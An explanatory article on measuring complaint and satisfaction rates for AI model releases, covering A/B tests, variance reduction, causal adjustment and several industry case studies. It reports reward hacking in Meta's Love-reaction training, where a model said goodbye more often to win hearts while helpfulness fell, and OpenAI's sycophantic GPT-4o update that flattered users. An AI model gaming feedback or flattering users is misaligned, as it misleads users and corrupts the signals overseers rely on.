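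They also tried a mixed-effects model, a standard tool for repeated measurements. Its standard error was fine, but it estimated an average of 0.547 when the true average was 0.667, because it weighted every cluster equally regardless of size. A company can reasonably want the complaint rate of either the average user or the average conversation, but it should say which it means, since a quarter of the users in the table above have 70% of the conversations.

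### Adjusting for behaviour before the experiment

Some of the noise comes from people who would complain a lot under any version. CUPED (Controlled Experiments Using Pre-Experiment Data) removes part of this noise. According to *From Augmentation to Decomposition* (Deng, Hagar and colleagues, 2023), a 2013 paper brought the method into wide use, and the major experimentation platforms have since adopted it.

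Let $X$ be each user's complaint rate in the month before the experiment, with averages $\bar X_A$ and $\bar X_B$ in the two arms. The adjusted effect is

$$(r_B - r_A) - \theta(\bar X_B - \bar X_A)$$

The number $\theta$ is the slope from a regression of complaints during the experiment on earlier complaints. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.4 and, before the experiment, version B's users happened to complain in 2.2% of their conversations and version A's users in 2.0%. The company subtracts $0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.08$ points, and the estimated effect falls from 1.0 point to 0.92.

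Adjusting for earlier complaints adds no bias because they happened before the random assignment to arms, as *Variance reduction combining pre-experiment and in-experiment data* (2024) explains. Adjusting for the length of conversations during the experiment could remove part of the effect, since the assistant version may have changed that length.

*Ensuring Trustworthy Online A/B Testing* (2026) derives the best value of $\theta$ and the resulting variance. If the correlation between earlier and later behaviour is $c$, the variance is multiplied by $1 - c^2$. A correlation of 0.5 would cut the number of conversations needed from 81,000 to about 61,000, but a correlation of 0.2 would cut it by only 4%. The correlation for complaints is likely to be nearer 0.2, because most people have no earlier complaints. *Improving Sensitivity in A/B Tests* (2025) notes that many metrics have no earlier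 data or only earlier data that predict nothing. Earlier usage may predict complaints better than earlier complaints do, and CUPED works with either.

### Looking at the results early

A manager who checks a dashboard every morning will be tempted to stop the comparison as soon as the difference becomes significant. Doing so raises the false positive rate above 5%, because each check is another opportunity for one to occur. If the two versions are identical, five equally spaced checks produce at least one significant result about 14% of the time, and ten checks about 19%.

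Sequential testing sets a stricter threshold so that the company can check results repeatedly without raising the overall false-alarm rate. With five planned checks, Pocock's standard rule requires a test statistic of 2.41 each time instead of 1.96. The O'Brien-Fleming rule starts at 4.56 and falls to 2.04 by the last check, so it stops the test early only for a very large difference and otherwise loses little statistical power. Some platforms use always-valid intervals, which remain correct however often people check but are wider than an ordinary interval at any fixed date. A company releasing a new model probably wants a rule like these anyway, so that it can stop quickly if complaints rise sharply.

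Early results also tend to exaggerate the effect if the company stops the test when they look good. In *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration*, the first stage of the A/B test raised the share of users who solved their problem without help by 5.1 percentage points, with an interval from −2 to +12. The team didn't claim this as a success, and the gain was smaller when more users joined.

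A statistically sound stopping date can still come before users have adjusted to the new version. A chatty new version may please people for a week and irritate them after a month. People who liked the old version sometimes complain about the new one until they get used to it. Plotting the difference in complaint rates by days since each user first used the new version can reveal both patterns, and so can looking separately at newcomers, who never used the old version. Neither method helps much if the experiment lasts only a week.

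### Cursor's test of semantic search

Cursor makes a code editor with an AI agent that has to find the relevant parts of a user's codebase. *Improving agent with semantic search* (Heule, Jia and Jain, 2025) describes an A/B test in which both groups used the same model. One group's agent could search by meaning, so it could find the right code for a question like "where do we handle authentication?" even if the code used different words. The other group's agent had only traditional tools, which match text patterns.

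Dissatisfied follow-up requests were 2.2% more common without semantic search. Code the agent wrote with semantic search was 0.3% more likely to stay in the codebase, or 2.6% more likely in codebases with at least 1,000 files. The design is a good example of testing one part of the system, because the model alone can't explain a difference in complaints.

The post's text gives no sample size or confidence interval for any of these figures. It doesn't say whether Cursor randomised users or conversations, or whether users knew which tools their agent had. It also doesn't say whether 2.2% is a relative increase or a rise in percentage points, though the relative reading seems more likely because the post calls the effect small. For an assistant with a 2% complaint rate, detecting a relative increase of 2.2% would take about 1.6 million independent conversations per arm, while detecting a rise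 of 2.2 percentage points would take about 1,000.

Cursor says the effect is small because many requests need no search. If only one request in five did, a 2.2% increase overall would mean an 11% increase among those requests. To address this dilution, the results can be split by codebase size, as Cursor did for code retention, because the size doesn't depend on the arm. Analysing only the requests that used semantic search wouldn't work, because nobody in the other arm could use it and so that arm would have no comparable requests.

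### Meta's test of models trained on Love reactions

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues studied praise instead of complaints. Users of Meta's assistant can press on a message to leave a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one. The team trained a program to predict these reactions and used its predictions as one of the rewards in training the assistant.

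They randomly assigned users to three models that differed only in the weight of this reward, which was 0 in the baseline, 0.1 in the moderate version and 0.3 in the aggressive one. Each arm covered at least a million prompts. The rate of Love reactions rose by 9.7% in the moderate arm and 28% in the aggressive arm.

Han and colleagues give confidence intervals. As a percentage of the baseline rate, the moderate gain runs from about 0.7% to 19%, and the aggressive gain from about 19% to 37%. But their formula treats each prompt as independent, although the team assigned users rather than individual prompts. This makes the moderate result fragile. If the true variance is only 18% larger than they assumed, the gain is no longer significant, and ten prompts per user with a within-user correlation of 0.02 would increase the variance by that much. The aggressive result is much safer because it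 would remain significant even if the variance were more than eight times as large as they assumed.

People often leave a heart when they say goodbye, and the aggressive model learned to say goodbye more often. The share of responses containing "bye" was 0.72% in the baseline, 2.0% in the moderate version and 2.8% in the aggressive one, which sometimes repeated its farewells while the user was still talking. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. Helpfulness, as scored by a separate program, fell by 4% for the moderate model and 16% for the aggressive one. Users did give more hearts, but it would be a mistake to read the 28% increase as an improvement in quality.

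### PULSE and the coding agent

*How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, 2026) reports A/B tests on OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, with 15,000 users and more than 36,000 sessions. After the agent finished a piece of work, the chat prompted the user for a rating out of five stars, but only about 5% of sessions received one.

The team assigned variants by conversation, so users kept the same variant when they returned to a conversation but could get a different variant when they started a new one. This allows the carry-over described earlier, but it probably matters little here because only 12.75% of the users who gave ratings did so in more than one session. The paper doesn't report whether the team hid the variant from users.

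With so few ratings, ordinary intervals were wide. The team's method, PULSE, trains a program to predict the rating from 15 features, such as the user's sentiment and whether the agent pushed code, and applies it to the unrated sessions as well. The estimated average for each variant is

$$\text{mean rating} + \lambda\,(\text{mean prediction, unrated} - \text{mean prediction, rated})$$

The weight $\lambda$ depends on how well the predictions track the real ratings, so useless predictions get a weight near zero. The effects on satisfaction were as follows, with 95% intervals in brackets.

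| Change | Ratings only | With predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4 | +3.9% (−4.0 to 11.8) | +5.0% (2.0 to 8.1) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 to GPT-5 | −7.5% (−13.6 to −1.3) | −6.9% (−11.6 to −2.1) |
| Showing the user the agent's plan | +5.3% (−0.3 to 10.9) | +3.1% (1.4 to 4.9) |
| Different memory setting | +3.2% (−4.7 to 11.0) | +5.8% (−1.6 to 13.2) |

The intervals narrowed by about 40% on average, and two comparisons became significant. However, PULSE assumes that rated and unrated sessions come from the same population. Chen and colleagues compared them on the 15 features and found only one moderate difference, with rated sessions containing more user messages. This gives the assumption some support, but people who rate could also be harsher or kinder than those who don't, and no feature of the session would show this.

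The comparison with GPT-5 also shows that a company that counted only complaints in follow-up messages could have picked the model its users liked less. Users sent an average of 13.5 messages per session with GPT-5 and 19.2 with Claude Sonnet 4, which Chen and colleagues interpret as people giving up earlier on GPT-5. A language model that read the users' messages found evidence that the agent had misunderstood the user in 18% of GPT-5 sessions and 28% of Claude sessions, and evidence of unfinished work in 35% and 46%. GPT-5 therefore appeared to fail less often, even though users rated it lower. This may be partly because people who leave early write fewer messages in which to complain.

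### When a successful experiment recommends flattery

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, after the update had passed an A/B test. OpenAI withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company came to release a sycophantic model. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It then gave the new model to a small number of users and measured their thumbs ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons and usage. These results looked good, as did the automated tests. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test among its launch checks, and it gave more weight to the user results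 and released the model.

OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's hidden instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

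Nothing in this account suggests that the randomisation failed or that the sample was too small. The test users apparently liked the model. OpenAI had used thumbs clicks both to train the model and to judge it, so a model that had learned to win approval would score well. The high approval ratings for potentially disempowering conversations in *Who's in Charge?* support this explanation. A larger experiment on the same metrics would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision.

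The evidence about the cause is weaker, and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. It thinks several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately may have combined to cause the problem, and that thumbs data probably amplified it. OpenAI gives no figures from the A/B test, so outsiders can't tell whether the update reduced thumbs-down clicks, increased thumbs-up clicks or did both.

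The company has since promised to block launches over problems such as sycophancy even when A/B tests look good. The equivalent precaution in an experiment on complaint rates is to have experts judge a random sample of conversations from each arm, including those that drew no complaint, without knowing which version was used. If version B draws fewer complaints but the experts find more false praise in its answers, the company shouldn't count the lower complaint rate as an improvement.

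## Adjusting for differences in tasks, users and reporting

The company in the first section's invented example ran version A in March and version B in April, without randomising, and the complaint rate rose from 2.0% to 3.15%. It can't go back and randomise, but its logs record what people asked for. Sorting those requests by difficulty makes version B look much better.

| Requests (invented figures) | March conversations | Complaints, version A | Rate | April conversations | Complaints, version B | Rate |
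|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80,000 | 800 | 1.0% | 50,000 | 450 | 0.9% |
| Hard | 20,000 | 1,200 | 6.0% | 50,000 | 2,700 | 5.4% |
| All | 100,000 | 2,000 | 2.0% | 100,000 | 3,150 | 3.15% |

Version B draws fewer complaints on both easy and hard requests. The overall complaint rate still rises because hard requests, which draw complaints six times as often as easy ones, grew from a fifth of all requests to half. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox.

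Direct standardisation asks what version B's complaint rate would have been with March's task mix:

$$0.8 \times 0.9\% + 0.2 \times 5.4\% = 1.80\%$$

Version A's rate on the same mix was 2.00%, so version B did better by 0.20 percentage points.

To split the rise of 1.15 points, the company can start from March and change one thing at a time. Version A's complaint rates with April's task mix would give $0.5 \times 1\% + 0.5 \times 6\% = 3.50\%$. The new mix therefore adds 1.50 points, and switching to version B then takes off 0.35:

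$$3.15 - 2.00 = (3.50 - 2.00) + (3.15 - 3.50) = 1.50 - 0.35$$

Changing the version first gives a different split, −0.20 for the version and +1.35 for the mix. Both splits are correct. They differ because version B's advantage is 0.1 points on easy requests and 0.6 on hard ones, so it counts for more when hard requests are common. Anyone who publishes one of these splits should say which order they used.

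### Standardisation, regression and matching

With any number of categories $k$, the standardised rate and its approximate standard error are

$$r^{\text{std}} = \sum_k w_k r_k, \qquad SE = \sqrt{\sum_k w_k^2\, \frac{r_k(1-r_k)}{n_k}}$$

Here $w_k$ is the share of category $k$ in the chosen task mix, $r_k$ is the version's complaint rate in that category, and $n_k$ is the number of conversations behind that rate. In the example, the difference of −0.20 points has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.32 to −0.08. The calculation treats conversations as independent. If repeat conversations by the same people increased the variance more than threefold, as in one row of the previous section's table, the interval would include zero.

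Standardisation requires every category to contain conversations from both months. If people start asking for video editing in April, the March data can't show how version A would have handled it. Standardisation also requires the March and April conversations within each category to be alike in everything else that affects complaints, which the data can't confirm. For example, if users' standards rose between the two months, April's complaint rates would go up in every category, making version B look worse than it is.

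Categories also multiply quickly. Twenty kinds of task, ten languages and five kinds of user make 1,000 categories, with an average of 100 conversations and two complaints each. Analysts usually turn to regression at this point, often a logistic regression:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta V + \gamma_1 x_1 + \gamma_2 x_2 + \dots$$

where $p$ is the chance of a complaint, $V$ is 1 for version B and 0 for version A, and the $x$ terms describe the task and the user. The number $e^\beta$ is the factor by which version B multiplies the odds of a complaint. In the example it is 1.59 if the analyst leaves out difficulty and about 0.90 if she includes it. She can then use the fitted model to predict the chance of a complaint under version B for every March conversation, and average the predictions to get a standardised rate.

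Regression handles sparse categories by assuming a pattern. The formula above assumes that version B multiplies the odds by the same factor for every kind of request, unless the analyst adds terms that let the factor vary. It also produces a prediction for version A on video editing, a task version A never did. A plain linear regression gives a difference of −0.26 points here, but it gives more weight to categories with plenty of data from both months, so the figure describes a task mix that nobody chose.

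Matching avoids assuming a particular relationship between conversation traits and complaints. The analyst pairs each April conversation with a March conversation that has the same recorded traits, then compares complaints across the pairs. If she uses each conversation only once, she gets 50,000 easy pairs but only 20,000 hard ones, and version B is better by 0.24 points. This leaves out 30,000 of April's hard conversations, the kind that skewed the original comparison. If she reuses March conversations, she can keep all of April's, and version B is better by 0.35 points, though this estimate is noisier. Matching still can't balance traits that nobody recorded, and neither can the related method of weighting conversations by their assignment probability.

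Users' backgrounds are worth recording as well as their tasks. For *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) surveyed people from technology-focused online communities and professional networks. Among ChatGPT users, those who had started with it rated it 1.34 points higher on a five-point scale than those who had come from a competitor. The paper attributes the difference to habit, but people who started with ChatGPT and disliked it may have already left. Either way, an influx of users from a rival could change the complaint rate even if they brought the same tasks.

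### Labelling difficulty without the model's answers

Suppose an analyst labels a request hard whenever the assistant got it wrong or took a long time. If version B gets an easy request wrong, the analyst counts that request and the complaint about it in the hard category. Version B's record on easy requests then looks better than it is.

The label should depend only on what the user sent before any answer, which usually means the first message and its attachments. Later messages are unsuitable because a bad first answer can turn a request for a simple chart into an hour of corrections. The person or program that assigns the labels shouldn't know the month or the version. Both months should be labelled in one shuffled batch with the same instructions, so that a change in the labelling isn't mistaken for a change in the tasks.

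The company could instead measure difficulty by asking experts how long a competent person would need for each task, or by having a third model attempt every request several times and recording its failure rate. The third model should not be closely related to version A or B, since related models may fail on the same requests.

Even small labelling errors can change which version looks better. Suppose the labeller puts 20% of easy requests in the hard category and 20% of hard requests in the easy one. Hard requests then make up 6% of March's "easy" category but 20% of April's, because April had more hard requests to mislabel. Version B's standardised rate rises from 1.80% to 2.66%, which makes it look clearly worse than version A. In this example, an error rate of 4% eliminates version B's advantage. A company should check a sample of labels by hand before relying on a difference as small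 as 0.20 points.

### Controls that the version can change

Some features of a conversation, such as its length, depend partly on which version answered. Suppose users complain in 1% of short conversations and 5% of long ones under either version. With version A, 20% of conversations are long. Version B makes more small mistakes that users have to sort out, so 40% of its conversations are long. The overall complaint rates are 1.8% for version A and 2.6% for version B. An analyst who compares only conversations of the same length finds no difference, even though version B caused the entire increase.

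Length is a mediator here, meaning that the version affects length, which in turn affects whether users complain. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) calls adjusting for anything that happens after treatment "almost always a bad idea".

Adjusting for refusals can make two versions of an assistant appear to differ even when every user would react the same way to both. Suppose each version receives the same 1,000 requests, of which 800 are clear and 200 are vague. Version A refuses the vague requests, while version B attempts them. With either version, users complain about 2% of the clear requests and 10% of the vague ones, for a total of 36 complaints. If the analyst drops refusals because they aren't proper answers, only clear requests remain for version A. Its complaint rate falls to 2%, while version B's stays at 3.6%.

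Collider bias can occur when an analyst selects on something that both the assistant's version and another cause of complaints affect. *Effects conditional on post-treatment events generated by independent mechanisms* (2026) points out that it occurs even in randomised trials. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives the medical example of a treatment that saves more weak patients, which can't be judged fairly by comparing only the survivors.

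*Regression and Causality* (2020) explains that adjusting for a variable that comes after treatment can sometimes help to remove confounding. For example, a user might mention in her third message that she is an accountant, which was true before either version answered. But whether she mentions it may depend on the answers she got, so the company would do better to take her occupation from her account details.

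Even the task mix can be a mediator. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) discusses admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, where women were admitted at a lower rate overall but the gap largely disappeared within departments. If gender influences which department people apply to, a comparison within departments leaves out the effect gender has on admission through that choice. In the running example, people may have noticed that version B was better at hard tasks and brought it more of them. Version B would then have caused some of the 1.50 points that the split assigns to the mix. The −0.35 would still be its effect on a given set of requests, but not its full effect on the complaint rate.

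If hard requests began to increase in mid-March, before version B launched, version B can't have started the increase. If they began to increase after the launch, both explanations are still possible.

### Weighting by reporting probability

Adjusting for tasks still only compares complaints, and the company may want to know how many users were dissatisfied. If it knows the reporting probability $\pi(x)$ of a dissatisfied user with recorded traits $x$, it can estimate the number by adding up

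$$\sum_{\text{complaints } i} \frac{1}{\pi(x_i)}$$

In the first section's example, 2% of dissatisfied novices and 20% of dissatisfied experts report, so the company gets one complaint from a novice and ten from experts. With these weights, the novice's complaint counts as 50 dissatisfied people and each expert's as five, which gives the correct total of 50 in each group.

The company can't estimate $\pi(x)$ from ordinary logs, because they don't show which silent users were dissatisfied. It would have to ask a random sample of users whether they were satisfied, though some wouldn't answer, and then check which of the dissatisfied ones had complained.

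An easier option is to weight the people who gave feedback so that they resemble the whole user base. *Integrating Multi-Label Classification and Generative AI for Scalable Analysis of User Feedback* (2026) does this for voluntary user surveys with raking, which adjusts the weights until the totals for each recorded trait match those of the user base. This works if happy and unhappy people with the same traits are equally likely to respond.

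Weighting responses by users' recorded traits fails if the decision to respond depends on satisfaction itself. Suppose 1,000 users have identical recorded traits, and 100 of them are dissatisfied. If 20% of the dissatisfied users click thumbs-down and 5% of the satisfied users click thumbs-up, the company sees 20 thumbs-down and 45 thumbs-up. Every response gets the same weight because the users have the same traits, so the estimated share of dissatisfied users is 31%, when the true share is 10%.

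Feedback may overrepresent satisfied users as well as unhappy ones. Hong and Potteiger (2026), in *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, found signs that satisfied customers were more likely to leave ratings in a study of 8,880 customer-support sessions at a consumer-goods firm. Customers rated 537 of the sessions, or 6%. GPT-4.1 read each transcript and predicted the customer's satisfaction on a five-point scale. The predictions averaged 3.62 for the rated sessions and 2.91 for the rest.

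There are good reasons to doubt the size of this gap. Dimension Labs produced the paper and did the scoring with its own software. It could check the predictions only in sessions that customers had rated, where the correlation between predictions and ratings was 0.65. In 44 of the sessions whose transcripts the researchers read, the prediction was at least two points too low. In 29 of those, the problem was still unsolved when the conversation ended but the customer gave a good rating, often because the assistant had passed the case on. If unrated sessions end this way more often than rated ones, the software's tendency to predict ratings that are too low would explain part of the gap.

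Recorded traits also give little information about how harshly a person judges. *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025) reports interviews in which users' explicit ratings were much more lenient than their comments and only weakly correlated with them. Weighting by country or subscription plan would not correct this mismatch.

### Anthropic's thumbs data

*Who's in Charge?*, the paper on potentially disempowering conversations with Claude, also looks at trends over time. It uses conversations that users had rated, because Anthropic keeps these longer than ordinary Claude.ai conversations. The sample includes about 43,000 conversations for each full month from October 2024 to October 2025. The share with a thumbs-up was 75.7% in the first month, fell to 72.8% in December, and reached 83.7% in the last month.

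The paper calls the people who click a "self-selected subset". They may be more likely to rate conversations that went very well or very badly, so the paper advises against comparing these rates with ordinary traffic. It says that trends within the data are still informative, but that they may also reflect changes in how people give feedback. The odds of a thumbs-up rose by a factor of about 1.65 over the year. If satisfaction had not changed, satisfied users would have had to become 1.65 times as likely to click, relative to dissatisfied ones, to produce this rise. That would be a big shift, but the published figures don't rule it out. The researchers took the same number of ratings every month, so the sample can't show whether clicking became more common.

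The researchers were mainly interested in disempowerment potential, which became more common in the rated conversations. They checked whether a change in topics could explain the increase, using the same logic as the table of easy and hard requests. High-risk topics, such as mental health and personal relationships, took up a larger share. But disempowerment potential also became more common within those topics, so the change in topics can't fully explain the increase.

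Selection could still explain part of the increase. As models improve, fewer people have basic failures to complain about, so sensitive conversations can make up more of the rated sample without becoming more common in actual use. The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it happened over several months, and the researchers don't attribute it to any model version.

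### How large a hidden difference would have to be

Nobody can list every difference between March and April. A sensitivity analysis instead calculates how large an unrecorded difference would have to be to overturn the result. In the running example, version B's standardised complaint rate is 0.90 times version A's. Suppose some users are working to a deadline and complain $\gamma$ times as often as others. If they make up a share $p_A$ of users in March and $p_B$ in April, regardless of the difficulty of the task, they distort the ratio by a factor of

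$$\frac{1 + (\gamma - 1)\,p_B}{1 + (\gamma - 1)\,p_A}$$

This difference explains all of Version B's advantage if the factor equals 0.90. The table shows what would make the factor 0.90 if 30% of March's users had a deadline.

| How much more often deadline users complain (invented figures) | April share that erases version B's advantage |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 7% |
| 2 times | 17% |
| 3 times | 22% |
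| 6 times | 25% |

The share of users with deadlines could plausibly fall from 30% to 17%, especially if the financial year ends in March.

The E-value summarizes this in one number. For a ratio $R$ above 1, it is $R + \sqrt{R(R-1)}$, and for a ratio below 1 the analyst first takes the inverse. For 0.90, the E-value is 1.46. A hidden trait that raises complaints by a factor of 1.46, and is 1.46 times as common in one month as in the other, could be just strong enough to explain the result. If one of these factors is smaller, the other has to be larger. The corresponding factors for task difficulty were much larger, at 6 and 2.5.

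The hidden trait would need much larger factors, about 2.9, for version B to have really increased complaints from 2.00% to 3.15% on the same tasks, as in the raw figures. The data are therefore decent evidence that version B did not cause the whole rise, but poor evidence that it is an improvement. If dissatisfied users reported 20% of the time in March and 18% in April, that change alone would account for version B's entire advantage.

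### Patient-mix adjustment in US hospital surveys

American hospital surveys have used this kind of adjustment for many years. The Hospital Consumer Assessment of Healthcare Providers and Systems (HCAHPS) is a national survey of patients about their hospital stays, with scores published for each hospital. Some groups of patients give higher scores than others. *Do effects of common case-mix adjusters on patient experiences vary across patient groups?* gives the common example that older patients are generally more positive. A hospital with younger patients could therefore score worse for the same care.

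HCAHPS's *Patient-mix Coefficients for October 2026* (2026) sets out the current adjustment. It covers age, education, self-rated overall and mental health, the language spoken at home, and whether the patient had planned the stay. It also covers how quickly the patient replied, and the patient's sex combined with the type of care (medical, surgical or maternity). With two further terms that let the effect of age vary by type of care, there are 21 in all. The adjusted score is

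$$y' = y + \sum_{j=1}^{21} a_j\,(h_j - m_j)$$

where $y$ is the hospital's score, $h_j$ is its average on trait $j$, $m_j$ is the national average, and $a_j$ is the published adjustment for that trait. Take an invented hospital where 80% of patients give the best answer about communication with nurses. Its patients rate their overall health half a step worse than average on a five-step scale. The adjustment is 3.42 points per step, so the hospital gains 1.71. Planned stays are 20 percentage points more common there than nationally, and patients with planned stays tend to be more positive, so it loses 0.96. Its adjusted score is about 80.8%.

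HCAHPS first adjusts for whether patients answered by mail, phone or web. These adjustments are generally larger than those for patient mix, according to HCAHPS. Estimating them required a randomised experiment, and HCAHPS reports that the government ran a new one in 2021. An AI company could similarly estimate how feedback buttons affect responses by randomly assigning different buttons to users of the same model.

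Adjusting for how quickly patients reply partly addresses selection in who responds, since late repliers are less positive on every published measure and may resemble people who never reply. But it can't replace the missing answers. Roberts, Yao and colleagues (2020), in *Income Disparities and Nonresponse Bias in Surveys of Patient Experience*, point out that research finding no meaningful disparities for disadvantaged patients had used only returned surveys.

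The adjustment for self-rated health may also break the rule about mediators, because patients rate their health after they leave the hospital. A hospital that leaves patients in worse health could therefore get a higher adjusted score.

The moral objection to adjustment is that it can excuse poor service. Obas, Storari and Giuliani (2025), in *Case-mix Adjustment of Patient Reported Experience Measures (PREMs)*, reviewed seven European studies with about 300,000 patients. All seven supported some adjustment, but the review notes that people may take it as permission to give certain groups worse care. If a hospital treats minority patients badly and the formula attributes their low scores to how that group tends to rate care, the adjusted score no longer shows the bad treatment.

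One study in the review compared cancer care in London with care in the rest of England. In one result, the odds ratio for London rose from 0.68 to 0.83 after adjustment for patients' age, sex, ethnic group and type of cancer. *Do Differential Response Rates to Patient Surveys Between Organizations Lead to Unfair Performance Comparisons?* argues against also adjusting for London itself, because this would remove real differences in quality. An AI company would make the same mistake if it adjusted for which data centre answered each user, since a slow data centre is part of the system.

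Four of the seven studies recommended publishing adjusted and unadjusted scores side by side, which seems right for complaint rates too. In the running example, the company would report the unadjusted rate of 3.15% alongside the adjusted rate of 1.80%, as well as the 5.4% rate for hard requests, which made up half of April's conversations.

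## Telling a changed model from changed expectations and outside events

Adjusting for tasks can't account for a change that affects every kind of task at once. Suppose a company releases a new version of its assistant on the same day that a rival launches a much-praised product, and that evening the company's servers fail for three hours. If complaints rise that week, the company can learn from its logs what people asked for, but not how many of the complaining users would have been content if the rival had launched a month later.

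Reactions to real model releases are also hard to attribute to model quality alone. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) compared Reddit posts from before and after releases. The worst reaction was to DeepSeek R1, where the share of negative posts rose by 16 percentage points. But the number of posts also grew from 119 to 2,253, so most of the later ones probably came from new people, and many complained about errors and downtime. When GPT-5 came out, the negative share rose by 10.3 points, but OpenAI had also removed GPT-4o, which some users had grown attached to. After GPT-4o's release, many users complained that they couldn't yet use the voice and video features shown in the launch demo.

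### Comparing the product with a frozen reference model

If complaints about a frozen reference model rise over the same period, a change in that model can't be the reason. Suppose the company sends some conversations to an old model, in the same interface and without telling users, and gets these complaint rates.

| Invented figures | Before the release | After the release | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
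| Product | 2.0% | 2.6% | +0.6 points |
| Frozen reference model | 2.0% | 2.5% | +0.5 points |

Difference-in-differences subtracts the reference's change from the product's:

$$(p_1 - p_0) - (f_1 - f_0) = (2.6 - 2.0) - (2.5 - 2.0) = 0.1$$

Here $p$ is the product's complaint rate, $f$ is the frozen model's, and 0 and 1 mark the periods before and after the release. The company would attribute 0.1 points of the rise to the product and the other 0.5 to whatever also affected the frozen model, such as the rival's launch, harder requests or stricter users. It doesn't need to know which of these was responsible to make this split.

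All four rates add noise. If each comes from 100,000 independent conversations, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.1-point difference runs from about −0.08 to 0.28. If the reference gets only 10,000 conversations in each period, the interval runs from −0.33 to 0.53, which is too wide to be useful for a difference this small.

If the reference is the version that the release replaced, and the company assigns users to it at random, the company is running a long randomised comparison. It can then compare the two rates after the release, 2.6% and 2.5%, and ignore the earlier ones. The earlier rates matter when the reference is a different model that already drew more or fewer complaints before the release.

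The company also has to decide where to run the reference model. If both models share the servers that failed, the outage raises both complaint rates, and subtracting one from the other removes its effect. If the reference model has its own servers, the effect remains in the difference. Either choice can be reasonable, because a server failure is a fault in the system but is unrelated to whether the new model is worse.

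### Checking that the shift is common to both

The calculation assumes that, without the release, complaints about the product would have risen by as much as complaints about the reference, which economists call the parallel trends assumption. This could fail if the rival's launch raises standards for coding and the product gets more coding requests than the reference does. It also fails if people who try the new version judge the old model more harshly afterwards. Part of the 0.5-point rise in complaints about the reference would then be due to the release, and subtracting the whole rise would make the release look better than it is.

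Whether the parallel trends assumption holds can also depend on the scale. *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (2020) examines this problem. Suppose that after a release, the product's complaint rate rises from 2.0% to 2.6%, while the rate for a weaker reference model rises from 4.0% to 5.0%. If stricter users add the same number of points to every model's rate, the product would have reached 3.0% without the release, so the release lowered the rate by 0.4 points. If they multiply every rate by the same factor, the product would have reached 2.5%, so the release raised the rate by 0.1 points. A reference that starts with about the same complaint rate as the product avoids the problem.

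The usual check, described in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), is to repeat the calculation for pairs of earlier months with no release between them. The answer should be close to zero. *Using Multiple Pre-treatment Periods to Improve Difference-in-Differences and Staggered Adoption Design* (2021) warns that even a perfect result can't confirm the assumption, which is about what would have happened after the release. The company still needs a reason to think the same events would affect both models equally.

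Passing the check can also mean very little. Suppose the product's complaint rate was already rising 0.1 points a month faster than the reference's. With 100,000 conversations behind each rate, a standard significance test would miss the difference about four times in five, even though it would account for the whole estimated effect. *Should We Adjust for the Test for Pre-trends in Difference-in-Difference Designs?* (2018) finds that the estimate is generally biased when a real difference in trends goes undetected.

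*Testing for equivalence of pre-trends in Difference-in-Differences estimation* (2023) reverses the burden of proof, so that researchers have to show that the earlier difference was negligible. That seems the better standard, but to show at the 5% level that the earlier drift was below 0.1 points a month, the company would need about 212,000 conversations for each rate, even if it estimated the drift at exactly zero. It would also have to assume that the drift got no worse after the release, and a rival's launch could suddenly make that assumption false. *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences* (2025) makes the assumption an explicit condition, which applies if the earlier violations stay below a limit that researchers set in advance.

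### Rising standards on Chatbot Arena

The best evidence that users' standards change comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors write a prompt and read answers from two anonymous models. Visitors vote for one answer, a tie, or "both are bad", and see the models' names only after voting. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes 1,260,967 of these votes, from May 2023 to August 2024, on pairs of models that had not changed. It includes dated versions that vendors publish as fixed, such as gpt-4-0314, and models with fixed, openly published weights. It excludes 23 model names, such as gemini-pro, that could refer to a model that changed over time.

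Their main regression gives every pair of models its own baseline:

$$\text{BothBad}_i = \alpha_{\text{pair}} + \beta \times \text{months since 1 May 2023} + \varepsilon_i$$

BothBad is 1 if vote $i$ is "both are bad" and 0 otherwise, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the part of the vote the regression does not explain. Because of the baselines, $\beta$ depends only on how verdicts on the same two models change over time. The estimate of $\beta$ was 1.71 percentage points a month, with a standard error of 0.18. The average share of "both are bad" votes was 17.1%.

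Few pairs lasted the whole period, and 92% of the votes date from 2024, so the regression estimates the trend from many overlapping pairs. A simpler check is to compare votes from May to October 2023 with votes from February to August 2024 for the fourteen pairs that drew at least fifty votes in each period. The "both are bad" share rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The increase was slower, at 1.10 points a month, among pairs that stayed on the site for at least six months, so projecting 1.71 points a month over several years would be risky.

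People's choices between the two answers barely changed. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model won about two thirds of the time. In 2024, the trend in this share was 0.00 points a month (standard error 0.13). If voters had become careless, or if the stronger models had deteriorated, the share should have fallen. It did fall during 2023, when votes were few and covered a small set of early models, so the evidence for a stable ranking starts in December 2023.

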